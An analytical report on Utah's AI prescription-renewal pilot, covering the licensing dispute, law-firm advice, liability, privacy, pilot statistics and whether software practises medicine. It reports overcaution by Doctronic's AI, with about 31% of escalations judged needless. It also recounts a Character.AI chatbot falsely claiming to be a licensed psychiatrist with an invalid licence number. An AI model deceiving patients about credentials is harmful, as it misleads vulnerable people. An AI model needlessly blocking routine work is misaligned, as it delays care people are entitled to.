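Little has been made public since July. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that month that a joint working group now existed and that the Office didn't want "any kind of infighting". The Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026) for July 16 lists the group as a topic, and the Board's September 17 agenda lists an update. Neither names the group's members or includes any recommendations. The two sides appear to be cooperating, but there is no sign that the Board has withdrawn its call for suspension.

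On July 30, Public Citizen and ten other organizations, including a union of teachers and health workers, asked the Federation to urge medical boards across the country to oppose AI renewal systems until regulators have reviewed them further.

In October, within ten months of announcing a pilot limited to renewals, Utah approved one for first prescriptions, Nolla Health's acne service, with two physicians checking each prescription at the start. The service will cost from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). It's unclear whether the working group saw the proposal first. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who also sits on the Office's advisory group, had warned about this kind of expansion. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk but says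 that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended.

### Where the sides part

Better consultation could settle the Board's complaint about being left out. Four other disagreements would remain.

Both sides accept that some renewals need clinical judgment, which is why the agreement requires the AI to send difficult cases to a doctor. The most basic question is whether software can reliably identify those cases from pharmacy records and what the patient tells it. Smith pointed out at the May meeting that the AI's interpretation is only as good as its information, and that patients leave things out, sometimes on purpose.

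The two sides also disagree about whether a waiver can stand in for a license. The state says the Legislature created the power to waive rules and the licensing agency agreed to use it. Opponents reply that a license does more than remove a legal barrier, because it shows that someone has trained for years and comes with ethical duties that software can't take on. Eric Bressman, a University of Pennsylvania doctor who doesn't oppose AI prescribing, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". He and other experts want the AI to meet standards like those for human doctors first.

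The sides also differ over who pays when a renewal causes harm. The state stresses that its agreements don't change patients' legal remedies, and Doctronic cites its insurance. Public Citizen responds that AI companies may use their contracts to protect themselves, and that patients may struggle to get the records they need to prove a case. Mello says the courts haven't settled who is liable, mostly because no one has brought them such a case.

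Finally, federal law may not permit the pilot. Neither the Board nor the state raised the issue in their April letters. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal and state law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Steinbrook doubts that "practitioner", the federal term for someone who may prescribe, can include software. Utah's agencies can't waive federal law, so an agreement between the Board and the Office wouldn't settle this question.

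## What law firms told their clients

Law firms began advising clinics, pharmacies and AI developers on the pilot soon after the state announced it in January, about three months before the Board's letter. Most took no position on it. One firm warned that the law on liability was unsettled and told providers to assume responsibility would be shared and consider their own exposure. Others focused more on whether the AI was practicing medicine or whether pharmacies could accept its renewals.

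Firms publish this advice in client alerts, which are short, free and partly meant to attract business. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* and Polsinelli's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* are both labeled "Attorney Advertising", and neither cites a court decision. Sheppard Mullin's footnotes cite only the state's press release and a federal executive order. Polsinelli used ChatGPT's answer to "a basic prompt" to show what can go wrong with refills. One of the three problems it lists is misuse of controlled substances, which the agreement excludes. The alerts show what worried lawyers in early 2026, but they are weak evidence of how a court would rule.

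### Who answers for a mistake

Sheppard Mullin's alert, which HealthExec's *3 legal concerns for providers using AI to refill prescriptions* dates to February 13, addresses malpractice directly, but in only one sentence. The firm calls the liability rules for AI in patient care "not yet fully settled" and tells providers to consider their own exposure in light of "shared accountability between AI systems and human clinicians". A patient can't sue an AI system or collect damages from it, so in practice the clinicians would share responsibility with Doctronic. The firm doesn't explain how they would divide the cost.

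The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems the patient has, according to Stanford Law School's summary of Mello's comments. It is not yet fully settled whether this still holds when a doctor's name is on a renewal that they never saw.

Dan Silverboard, a health care lawyer at Holland & Knight, took a firmer position in a general interview about AI tools that did not mention Utah. Shryock (2026) reports in *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* that Silverboard doubted an AI program would ever be solely responsible for harm, because "the provider must sign off on the recommendation". Many vendors' contracts require that sign-off and broadly disclaim the vendor's liability. Silverboard thought a vendor could still be liable if its program were wholly deficient, for example because the vendor had trained it on false data.

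That reasoning works for Phase One but not for Phase Three, in which doctors would never see most renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tries to address this in its FAQ by saying that a physician approves every refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". None of the firms considers whether approving a protocol once counts as approving each prescription that follows.

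Silverboard also advised doctors to note in the medical record whether they used AI, whether they followed its recommendation and why. A doctor reviewing renewals in Phase One could do this, but a named prescriber in Phase Three who hadn't seen the request could not.

Polsinelli read the agreement and counted 24 pages and 192 drugs, but its summary makes the waiver sound broader than it is. The summary describes such agreements as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability", although this one gives Doctronic no protection from an injured patient's lawsuit. It also reports that the Division will forgo enforcement over "any unlawful conduct" as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, but Clause B covers only the AI's renewals.

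Sheppard Mullin suggests that the pilot's "contractual malpractice coverage" might influence how courts assign responsibility. That description is a different mistake, or at least goes further than the signed October agreement, which doesn't require malpractice insurance. Doctronic says it bought a policy, and the Office's FAQ now describes insurance or self-insurance as a condition of its agreements. A clinic thinking of working with the company would need to see the policy before relying on it.

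### The firms that worried about something else

Dinsmore & Shohl's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (2026) mainly warns that the AI is practicing medicine, because it makes clinical judgments and prescribes drugs, which the law reserves for licensed professionals. The alert doesn't discuss malpractice or who would pay an injured patient.

The alert is more useful outside Utah than inside it because it covers unlicensed practice but not patient lawsuits. Utah's waiver reduces the first risk, but a patient could still sue a clinic there. In a state without a waiver, a company copying Doctronic's service would face both risks, and the rules against unlicensed practice could stop it before it treated its first patient.

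The firms also raised questions that go beyond Utah's agencies. Dinsmore & Shohl asked about the FDA, and Sheppard Mullin asked about the December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, Quarles asked whether pharmacies in other states can treat the AI's renewals as valid.

By the end of April, lawyers were writing about the Board's letter. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) summarizes the dispute and warns of similar tension in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which also have programs for waiving rules. It doesn't discuss liability or include advice for providers.

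Hooper Lundy & Bookman's summary reports a finding that Doctronic's platform was operating safely, but the Utah Department of Commerce had made that claim about the whole program, including its reviewing doctors. A program can be safe because its doctors catch the software's mistakes, so the claim is weak evidence of how safe the software would be without them.

The firm also repeats the state's description of reported incidents as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, those ratings applied to cases in which the AI and a clinician disagreed, and Doctronic supplied the analyses. The same page reports that outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, which the firm does not mention. The Office nevertheless concluded that the pilot's safeguards greatly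 limit the risk to typical users.

The firms' practical advice is mostly general. Dinsmore & Shohl suggests contacting one of its attorneys. Sheppard Mullin recommends assessing risks, getting clear patient consent, auditing regularly and following federal policy closely. Polsinelli offers five questions to ask about any AI system: what it is, what it is for, what data goes in, what it does as a result, and how accurate it is. The question about accuracy includes how much error the organization can tolerate, which is a good question for a renewal service.

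### Patient privacy

Sheppard Mullin devotes a section of its alert to privacy, which the Board and the state barely discussed in their April letters. The main federal law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It binds health care providers and insurers (covered entities) and the contractors that handle patient information for them (business associates). Doctronic's AI has to collect a lot of this information to confirm who the patient is and whether a renewal is suitable. The firm advises keeping the AI's access within HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard, which limits the use of health information to what a task requires.

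The alert assumes that HIPAA applies, which isn't always true of health chatbots. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's January post, *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch Health-Focused Version of Consumer LLMs* (2026), explains that information patients enter into such tools often falls outside HIPAA because the tool isn't acting as a covered entity. State privacy laws and federal rules on health data breaches may still apply. Doctronic's free, anonymous chatbot resembles those products. HIPAA is more likely to cover its renewal service, which looks more like an ordinary medical practice because it sends prescriptions to pharmacies under a physician's name.

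The agreement makes the question of whether HIPAA applies less urgent. It waives no privacy law, and in the attached proposal Doctronic promises to exceed HIPAA's security requirements and process only the minimum necessary information. The company must follow that proposal, so it owes these duties to the Office even if HIPAA doesn't apply. However, patients might not be able to enforce these duties because they are not parties to the agreement.

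This promise conflicts somewhat with critics' safety concerns, because they want the AI to have more information about each patient and privacy rules favor collecting less. Doctronic could satisfy both if a fuller record is necessary to renew a drug safely, but it would have to justify each kind of record it collects.

Sheppard Mullin reports that Doctronic has publicly promised not to use patient data to train future AI models, and recommends documentation and oversight to confirm that it keeps the promise. The firm doesn't mention that the proposal describes "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols". Clinical outcomes are information about patients, so this seems to conflict with the promise. Doctronic might answer that it uses only results combined across patients, or that it adjusts the system's rules without retraining the underlying model.

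De-identifying patient data might not solve the problem. Silverboard told Medical Economics that, on one reading of HIPAA, a vendor may train on identifiable patient data only to benefit the provider it works for, but has more freedom with de-identified data. Section 6(E) of the text that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published is stricter, forbidding Doctronic to sell user data or use it for advertising "or other commercial purposes", even after de-identifying it. Improving a product that Doctronic hopes to sell in other states could well count as a commercial purpose. Doctronic's best reply is that the state accepted the feedback loops when it signed the agreement, and that section 5(A) requires the company to follow the proposal that describes them.

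Sheppard Mullin also wants Doctronic to de-identify its monthly reports to the state or protect them in some other way. The agreement expressly requires the company to remove identifying details from the sample conversations it submits, but not from complaints or reports of harm. This matters because Utah's public records law may require the Office to release some of what it holds. According to the Office's FAQ, the reports are not a channel for identifiable patient records.

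### Where the alerts and the agreement differ

Two of the February alerts describe a different system of supervision from the one in the signed agreement.

| | Signed agreement | Sheppard Mullin | Dinsmore & Shohl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews before sending | First 250 patients in total | First 250 renewals in each drug class | First 250 renewals in each drug class |
| Doctor reviews after sending | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Mentioned, with no number | Not mentioned as a separate stage |
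| Long-term sample | 5–10% a month | Mentioned, with no number | About 10% |
| Stated drug exclusions | Controlled substances | Controlled substances, pain drugs, ADHD stimulants and injectables | None listed |

The Utah Department of Commerce press release that Sheppard Mullin cites contains neither the 250-per-class rule nor the exclusion of pain drugs. Both had already appeared in the press. On January 7, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) credited the rule to Politico. A day later, Nolan reported it in Fortune, along with the pain exclusion and a 10% sample, a figure from Doctronic co-founder Oskowitz. The firms probably relied on coverage like this or on Doctronic's own account.

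The press may have been describing what Doctronic intended. Axios wrote that the company itself was requiring doctors to review 250 prescriptions per class. Such a rule would have been stricter than the contract required, and Doctronic could have dropped it without breaching the contract until the later amendment made review by medication group binding.

The pain exclusion seems to be an imprecise reference to opioids. HLTH described the excluded drugs as "narcotics", and according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, the company excludes controlled substances, ADHD drugs and injectables. The formulary's "Pain & Inflammation" group has 26 entries, including celecoxib, naproxen and ketorolac, which are also on the agreement's list.

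The correct details were available before either alert came out. *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), a January 26 note from the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems, described all three review stages from the contract and listed pain among the conditions the drugs treat.

Some lawyers also described the pilot as if it had already reached its final phase. *Utah's AI Prescription Renewal Pilot Could Inform Policy* (Ghosh and Godfrey, 2026), a Law360 article published on February 5, described it as allowing renewals "without direct physician involvement". Dinsmore & Shohl wrote that the AI could prescribe "without human intervention". At the time, a doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

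These differences affect how a lawyer would judge the supervision. Suppose one in 50 patients wants to renew a blood thinner. Under the signed text, the pilot would become eligible for Phase Two after 250 patients, when doctors would have checked about five blood thinner renewals. If the requirement were 250 patients per drug class, they would have checked 250. If a patient later bled badly, a lawyer defending the company would much rather cite the larger number as evidence that the AI could handle such drugs.

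If Doctronic followed Dinsmore & Shohl's description, which leaves out the second stage, and checked only a tenth of renewals in Phase Two, it would be breaking the agreement and could lose the protection of clause B.

The error about pain drugs could lead a lawyer to overlook a danger. Naproxen raises the risk of bleeding in someone who takes apixaban, and the AI may renew both. The danger is even clearer with ketorolac, whose US label limits treatment with the tablets to five days because of the risk of serious bleeding and kidney damage. The shortest supply the AI can authorize is 30 days. A lawyer who believed that the pilot excluded pain drugs would have no reason to ask how the AI or the reviewing doctor handled requests for them.

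## Whether a renewal needs a clinician's judgment

The disputes over licensing and liability would matter less if software could reliably tell a routine renewal from a risky one. The evidence on whether Doctronic's AI can do this comes from a study the company published before the pilot and the pilot results the state released in May 2026. The study tested a different task. The pilot's results are more relevant, but they depend on the judgment of Doctronic's own doctors.

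### The urgent-care study

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared Doctronic's AI with human clinicians in 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth cases from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first described the problem to the AI, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received that note, saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. An OpenAI model then compared the two.

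The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 405 cases (81%), and the treatment plans were compatible in 496 (99.2%). The 81% probably understates the agreement, because a doctor who reread the mismatched pairs found that in 36 of them the AI and the clinician had made the same diagnosis in different words. Counting those as matches would raise the figure to about 88%. In the other mismatched pairs, the doctor preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in nine, but could easily tell which note was the AI's.

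Doctronic shared these numbers with state regulators, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the numbers impressed the Utah Department of Commerce.

The study's results are weak evidence about renewals, because the study didn't include any. The median patient was 39, and the most common complaints were sinusitis, flu and bronchitis. An urgent-care clinician has to work out what is wrong, whereas a clinician renewing a prescription already has a diagnosis and has to decide whether a drug the patient has taken for months is still working and still safe. That often depends on a blood test or a change in the patient's health since the last visit. The consequences of a mistake also differ, because most colds get better whatever the doctor does, while a patient may take a wrongly renewed drug every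 day for three months.

The high match on treatment is also weaker evidence than it looks. The clinicians had the AI's note before they saw the patient, and Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled them toward its conclusions. In one published example, a woman had a sore throat and the AI's top diagnosis was a viral infection. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat the woman for strep. The OpenAI model still counted the plans as matching. The AI had listed an antibiotic in case a test confirmed strep, and the clinician's written plan was mainly to go over the "plan of care from intake", apparently the AI's own.

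In another example, the AI recorded that a 66-year-old woman with thrush had had no recent changes in her medication, but the clinician found out that she had been taking Flagyl, an antibiotic, the week before. Both notes gave the same diagnosis and treatment, so the omission didn't affect the score. A similar omission could matter in a renewal, because the AI needs a complete list of drugs to check for interactions. The pilot's search of pharmacy records would probably have found the Flagyl, but it wouldn't find ibuprofen bought off the shelf.

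All eight authors, including Doctronic's founders, Pavelle and Oskowitz, own shares in the company. They acknowledge the study's main limitation, which is that it measured agreement rather than accuracy, since nobody followed the patients to see who got better. The study is decent evidence that the AI could take a coherent history by chat without inventing facts, and the current software may well be better than the March 2025 version. But as Eric Bressman told the Associated Press, Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. According to the same July report, Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026.

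### The pilot's first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report the main figures from the state's May data sheet on renewals. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or the need for new lab work. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate.

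Out of 1,000 recommended renewals, the first doctor would approve 910 and question 90. The second doctor would approve about 60 of those 90, leaving about 30 that neither doctor would approve based on the information the AI had gathered.

The 97% figure is generous because second doctors reviewed only the renewals that first doctors had questioned, not the 910 they had approved. If second doctors had reviewed all 1,000 renewals and questioned as many as the first doctors did, they would have questioned about 60 of those 910, and both doctors would have approved only about 850 of the 1,000. On the same assumption, two doctors would agree about 88% of the time. That fits the State of Utah's slides for the Board, which report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

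This is a real point in the AI's favor, since it suggests that many of the disagreements were matters on which careful doctors differ. It doesn't settle whether the AI can work alone. Most renewals are probably fine, so even software that approved everything would agree with doctors much of the time. A better test is how well the AI picks out the requests that need a doctor, and for that the escalated cases matter as much as the approvals. Reviewers judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. If those shares apply to every escalated case, 1,000 requests would divide like this:

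| AI's decision | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, wanted more information |
| Escalated to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87, saw no need for it |

By the first doctor's standard, 258 of the 1,000 requests needed a doctor or more information, and the AI flagged 193 of them, or 75%. If the second doctor's verdict overrides the first doctor's questions, the AI missed about 22 and flagged roughly 90%. Whether that is good enough depends on what was in the cases it missed.

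The table also bears on the Board's claim that every refill requires reassessment. Doctors thought the AI's information was enough to renew about 740 of the 1,000 prescriptions, including the 87 that the AI escalated needlessly. But the AI had already interviewed those patients about side effects, other drugs and changes in their health, which is a kind of reassessment. The figures therefore suggest that software can do much of the reassessment in a routine case, but not that reassessment is unnecessary.

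All of these percentages are less exact than they look. Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small, and neither outlet gave the number of cases. The state should have that number, since Doctronic must report its requests, approvals and denials each month, according to Healthesystems. If doctors had reviewed only 100 recommendations, a result of 91% would be compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%.

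### Disagreement and harm

A doctor can question a renewal without having found an injury or even a mistake. For example, a doctor might refuse to renew a thyroid drug without a recent blood test. If the test shows that the dose is too high, the doctor has prevented harm. If the result is normal, the renewal would have been harmless without the test, and the patient has waited unnecessarily. The published figures include both cases as disagreements and don't distinguish between them.

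The risk ratings are meant to separate them. In the first few months, Doctronic rated its disagreements no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk", and the state's later slides describe the level as "generally mild". The AI is therefore unlikely to have regularly recommended something dangerous. But the ratings can't rule out a rare, serious error, the kind that matters most once the AI is working alone.

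The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted no serious incident reports in roughly the first three months, which is reassuring about Phase One as a whole. But a doctor approved every renewal, so this doesn't show what the AI would have done unsupervised. The numbers were also too small to detect rare harm. If 250 patients went through a program without a serious injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as 12 per 1,000. An outside security test found potential weaknesses to deliberate misuse, which is a separate issue from how the system treats honest patients.

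Agreement doesn't prove that a renewal was safe, either. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug, the AI and the doctor could both approve the renewal without knowing about it, and the case would count as a success.

In Phase Three, the AI's recommendations would go straight to the pharmacy. Of every 1,000, a doctor would have questioned about 90, and two doctors would both have questioned 30. A doctor reviewing a random sample of 5–10% would see five to nine of the 90 and only two or three of the 30.

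The AI's behavior may also change before then. Boyd told the Associated Press that it had often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors, and Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of them. That would save patients some needless delays, but software that escalates less may miss more of the cases that do need a doctor. The 91% figure applies to the cautious version, so Doctronic would have to measure the new one separately. The state seems to understand the risk. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, it welcomed the overcaution and said of reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen."

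### What the company's doctors can show

The Phase One reviewers work for Doctronic, but they are licensed physicians who were approving real prescriptions, so they had professional reasons to be careful. They can spot a wrong dose, a dangerous drug combination or an answer that doesn't make sense. Their objections are especially credible because each one counts against their employer's product.

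Approvals from Doctronic's doctors are weaker evidence. The company needs a high rate of agreement to move to the next phase, and the doctors presumably know that. Even a doctor who feels no pressure may be prone to the automation bias that the American College of Physicians warned about.

In March, Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor on the Office's advisory group, criticized the pilot in JAMA Health Forum for having no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state has since partly addressed both complaints by publishing the May results and starting an outside review. The review's findings don't appear to be public yet, and the May figures are the latest available.

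The value of the outside review depends on what the reviewers were asked to do. The State of Utah's slides list both an "independent 3rd party evaluation" and "third-party validation of reported data". Validation could mean only checking that Doctronic counted correctly, which wouldn't show whether doctors were deferring to the AI when they approved its recommendations. In a proper test, outside doctors would judge the same requests using each patient's chart, without seeing the AI's recommendation, and evaluators would then follow the patients for a few months. After their own study, Hayat and colleagues similarly called for review by clinicians who haven't read the AI's note and for follow-up on how patients fare.

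The American College of Physicians also wants evaluators to use representative patients and report near misses. Choosing representative patients is difficult without knowing who uses the service, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded in its May memorandum that it didn't know what kinds of people were choosing to use it. They might be healthier than average and comfortable with technology, or they might have lost touch with their doctor. An error rate from one group wouldn't necessarily hold for the other.

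### Drugs that need regular checks

In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) accepts that renewing a stable patient's long-term drug is less risky than making a diagnosis, and objects mainly to the pilot letting companies set their own benchmarks and study performance after they launch. But the risk of a renewal depends a lot on the drug. In a New England Journal of Medicine article, the legal scholars Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh raise particular concerns about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose health can change quickly, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*.

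The Office says in its May memorandum that the formulary excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, and uses this as a reason not to insist on access to patients' full medical records. That claim is hard to reconcile with the formulary itself, which includes thyroid hormone and several blood pressure drugs that doctors normally monitor with blood tests.

It is also hard to square with the end of the same memorandum, which proposes tests and doctor's visits for drugs that are on the list:

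- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can upset the body's salt balance, Doctronic would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90.
- For long-term prednisone, a steroid, the patient would see a doctor at day 60 and every three months after that, with checks on blood sugar, bone density and the adrenal glands.
- For blood thinners such as apixaban, the patient would answer screening questions before each refill and see a doctor at about day 90. A doctor would then review the case twice a year, with current laboratory results on file.

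The memorandum would also bar the AI from renewing short steroid courses in which the dose falls day by day, and it suggests removing flecainide's whole class of heart rhythm drugs.

These precautions are sensible, but in proposing them the Office concedes much of the critics' point. A patient on prednisone who sees a doctor every three months could get a 90-day prescription at each visit and would hardly need the AI. For that drug, the Office's proposal effectively makes renewal require a clinician's judgment. It's less clear how far Doctronic has adopted these safeguards. The State of Utah's slides mention only "clarification of process on certain drugs".

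The Office makes a better argument when it compares the AI with ordinary practice, in which a covering doctor often works through a queue of refill requests with little attention to each. But it admits that good national data on how closely doctors review these requests are scarce. It also admits that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and that a single chat and a pharmacy record don't reliably capture that history. Speaking from experience, Smith, the Board's chair, likewise told the Associated Press that patients often come back after six months with a changed medical history.

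This suggests judging the formulary drug by drug. A 91% average could combine near-perfect agreement on allergy pills with much worse results on steroids. The later amendment, which moves each group of drugs through the phases separately, is an improvement, provided the state also publishes the results by group.

### The lost visit

Mello raises an objection that would apply even if the AI never made a mistake. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in, then check on other things during the visit. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello argues that replacing these visits would lose a crucial opportunity for preventive care. Someone who comes in about a cholesterol drug might leave with an appointment for a cancer screening they had been putting off. The AI asks only about matters relevant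 to the drug and the condition it treats.

The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can reveal a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. A patient who uses up an asthma inhaler faster than usual, for example, may have uncontrolled asthma. Software could detect that pattern from pharmacy records, perhaps more consistently than a busy doctor. It would have more trouble noticing that a patient looks unwell or catching a worrying remark at the end of a visit.

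In its reply to the Board, the Utah Department of Commerce stressed that patients must still see a physician, in person or by telehealth, at regular intervals. If Doctronic enforces this, the AI would only postpone visits. But the agreement sets no fixed interval, and a video call with one of Doctronic's doctors would count as a visit. That doctor can ask about a screening test but can't examine the patient in person, and may never see them again.

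Requiring a visit to renew a prescription works only if patients come, and those who can't get or afford an appointment may stop taking the drug instead. The Office's memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. For them, the AI may not be replacing a visit, though a renewal that takes half an hour also gives them one less reason to find a doctor.

The state could measure how much preventive care the pilot displaces by tracking whether Doctronic's patients see a doctor or get recommended screenings less often than similar people who renew in the usual way. About three months into the pilot, the Office had no robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most measures of patient outcomes for the later phases, when doctors would no longer check each renewal in advance.

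## Whether the AI is practicing medicine

Utah's definition of practicing medicine makes no exception for easy decisions, though the amount of judgment a renewal needs does matter for safety. A doctor who renews an allergy pill after a few seconds' thought is practicing medicine as much as one who adjusts a heart drug. The definition fits the act of renewing a prescription well, but it fits software badly because the Legislature wrote it with people in mind.

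### The definition, applied to a renewal

Under Utah's Medical Practice Act (Utah Code section 58-67-102), to practice medicine is to "diagnose, treat, correct, administer anesthesia, or prescribe" for any human disease or condition. The definition covers these acts "by any means or instrumentality" when "an individual", inside or outside Utah, performs them for a patient in the state.

The section doesn't define "prescribe", so a court would probably use the ordinary meaning, which includes authorizing a further supply of a drug. The AI may also be diagnosing, though only one of the listed acts is required. The Act's definition of "diagnose" includes determining the "extent" of a disease from information another person supplies, and the AI asks whether a patient's blood pressure drug is working.

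The Act covers conditions that are "physical or mental, real or imaginary", which include those treated by nearly every drug on the formulary. Birth control doesn't treat a disease, but the Act's phrase "other condition" is probably broad enough to cover it.

**The means.** Software is a means or instrumentality. It doesn't matter where the servers are, as long as the patient is in Utah.

The difficult element is "individual," which normally means a human being. On that reading, software, like a scalpel, cannot practice medicine, though someone who uses it may be doing so.

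Doctronic itself could be the one practicing medicine. Utah's general licensing law defines unlawful conduct as conduct "by any person", and in statutes "person" usually includes companies. Doctronic could argue that the definition of practicing medicine requires an individual and that a company is not one. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, because accepting it would let a company escape the licensing law by removing the humans from its service.

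The Act also treats some uses of the title "doctor" as practicing medicine, if they might lead a reasonable person to think that whoever uses it is a licensed physician. Bressman notes that Doctronic markets itself as an AI doctor. The company tells patients that they are dealing with AI, so few should be misled. But the Division's non-enforcement promise covers renewals, not advertising, so Doctronic would have to defend the label on its merits if it were challenged.

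Software couldn't qualify for a Utah medical license because the Utah Code requires a medical degree and, normally, 24 months of residency training. Practicing medicine without a license is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. A company can't be imprisoned, so a fine is the more realistic penalty for Doctronic.

### If the AI is the practitioner

One answer is that the AI practices medicine and Utah has excused it for now. The waiver supports this view, since the Division would have little reason to promise not to punish unlicensed practice if it saw none. Doctronic's executives also call their AI part of the practice of medicine. The weakness of this view is that the word "individual" may not cover an AI.

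Under this answer, the state has no license to revoke. The Division can suspend a doctor or put them on probation, and the doctor must disclose that discipline when applying for a license elsewhere. With the AI, the state can only act against the company or end the agreement.

Utah has more power over the AI than over a doctor in one respect. The Office can cancel Doctronic's agreement without giving a reason, whereas a doctor can contest a suspension at a hearing. But a cancellation involves no finding about what went wrong, so a regulator in another state would learn little from it.

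### If the doctor or the company is

The American Medical Association and the Federation of State Medical Boards both treat AI as a tool for clinicians. On that view, a doctor who prescribes with Doctronic's software is still the prescriber, just like a doctor who faxes a prescription. This fits Phase One well, because a doctor reviews and approves each request and the Division can discipline that doctor in the usual way.

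This argument is much weaker for Phase Three, when the named prescriber may never see the request. The Office says physicians approve those renewals through the protocol they set for the AI. Clinics do something similar when a doctor signs a standing order and nurses carry it out, but a nurse who applies the order carelessly can lose their own license. When software carries out the order, only the doctor has a license at stake. The Division has agreed not to discipline a doctor who merely lends their name, so in Phase Three there may be nobody for it to discipline.

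The company could instead be the one practicing medicine. Pennsylvania is testing that theory against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people chat with invented characters. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator told a character described as a "doctor of psychiatry" that he felt sad and tired, and the chatbot offered to assess him, claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number. The state accuses the company, not the chatbot, of practicing medicine unlawfully. The state wants a court order to stop this, and state law doesn't require it to show that anyone was hurt.

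Newsday (2026) reported that Character Technologies declined to comment on the suit but told the Associated Press that it warns users to treat everything its characters say as fiction. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that no court had yet ruled that the company broke the law.

Doctronic has better defenses than Character.AI, because it doesn't pretend that its AI is human and it had Utah's permission. But Doctronic's software authorizes medication, while Character.AI's chatbot only talked about it. A Pennsylvania ruling wouldn't bind a Utah court, but it could encourage other states to use their existing laws. *No AI Law, No Problem* (Brown, 2026), a law firm post about the case, argues that licensing laws probably already apply to AI tools as they do to people. Attorneys general seem to agree, at least about therapy. In December 2025, 39 of them, along with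 the attorney general of Washington, D.C., warned Character Technologies and 12 other technology companies that giving mental health advice without a license is illegal.

### If a renewal is administrative work

The last answer is that a routine renewal isn't medicine. The Office calls renewals repetitive administrative work. Dinsmore & Shohl also calls them "repetitive administrative tasks", but warns in the same alert that the AI is making clinical judgments.

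This argument has some merit, because much of the work consists of matching names, checking dates and sending a form to a pharmacy, none of which requires a medical degree. The Act also allows medical assistants to do certain tasks without a license, but its definition refers to an "unlicensed individual", which doesn't obviously cover software.

Renewing a prescription still requires a decision to prescribe, and the Act has no exception for prescribing the same drug again. Utah described the AI in its announcement as taking part in a medical decision. If renewals were administrative, Doctronic wouldn't have needed a waiver, any company could offer them without a license or a doctor on staff, and the Division would have no grounds to discipline anyone. Neither the state nor Doctronic has argued for that result.

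Under the most convincing reading of current law, renewing a prescription is practicing medicine, and the AI is a tool for doing it. In Phase One, the reviewing doctor is the one practicing. In Phase Three, it is probably Doctronic, which designs and runs the system and decides how cautious it should be. No Utah court has decided this question.

### Whether a company may practice medicine

Many states restrict companies from practicing medicine or employing doctors to do it, to keep owners from putting profit ahead of medical judgment. Lawyers call this the ban on the corporate practice of medicine.

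Utah only mildly restricts the corporate practice of medicine. Under the Utah Code's *Form of practice* (2026), a physician may practice "only as an individual licensee", but can do so as an employee or through an ordinary business corporation or a limited liability company. Doctronic can therefore employ Utah doctors. The state's Professional Corporation Act requires the founders of a professional corporation to hold licenses, but doctors don't have to use that kind of company.

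Under the Utah Code, a physician may let only licensed individuals practice medicine in a business, whatever its form. A Doctronic doctor who lends their name in Phase Three may be breaking this rule if the AI is the practitioner, but not if the AI is the doctor's tool.

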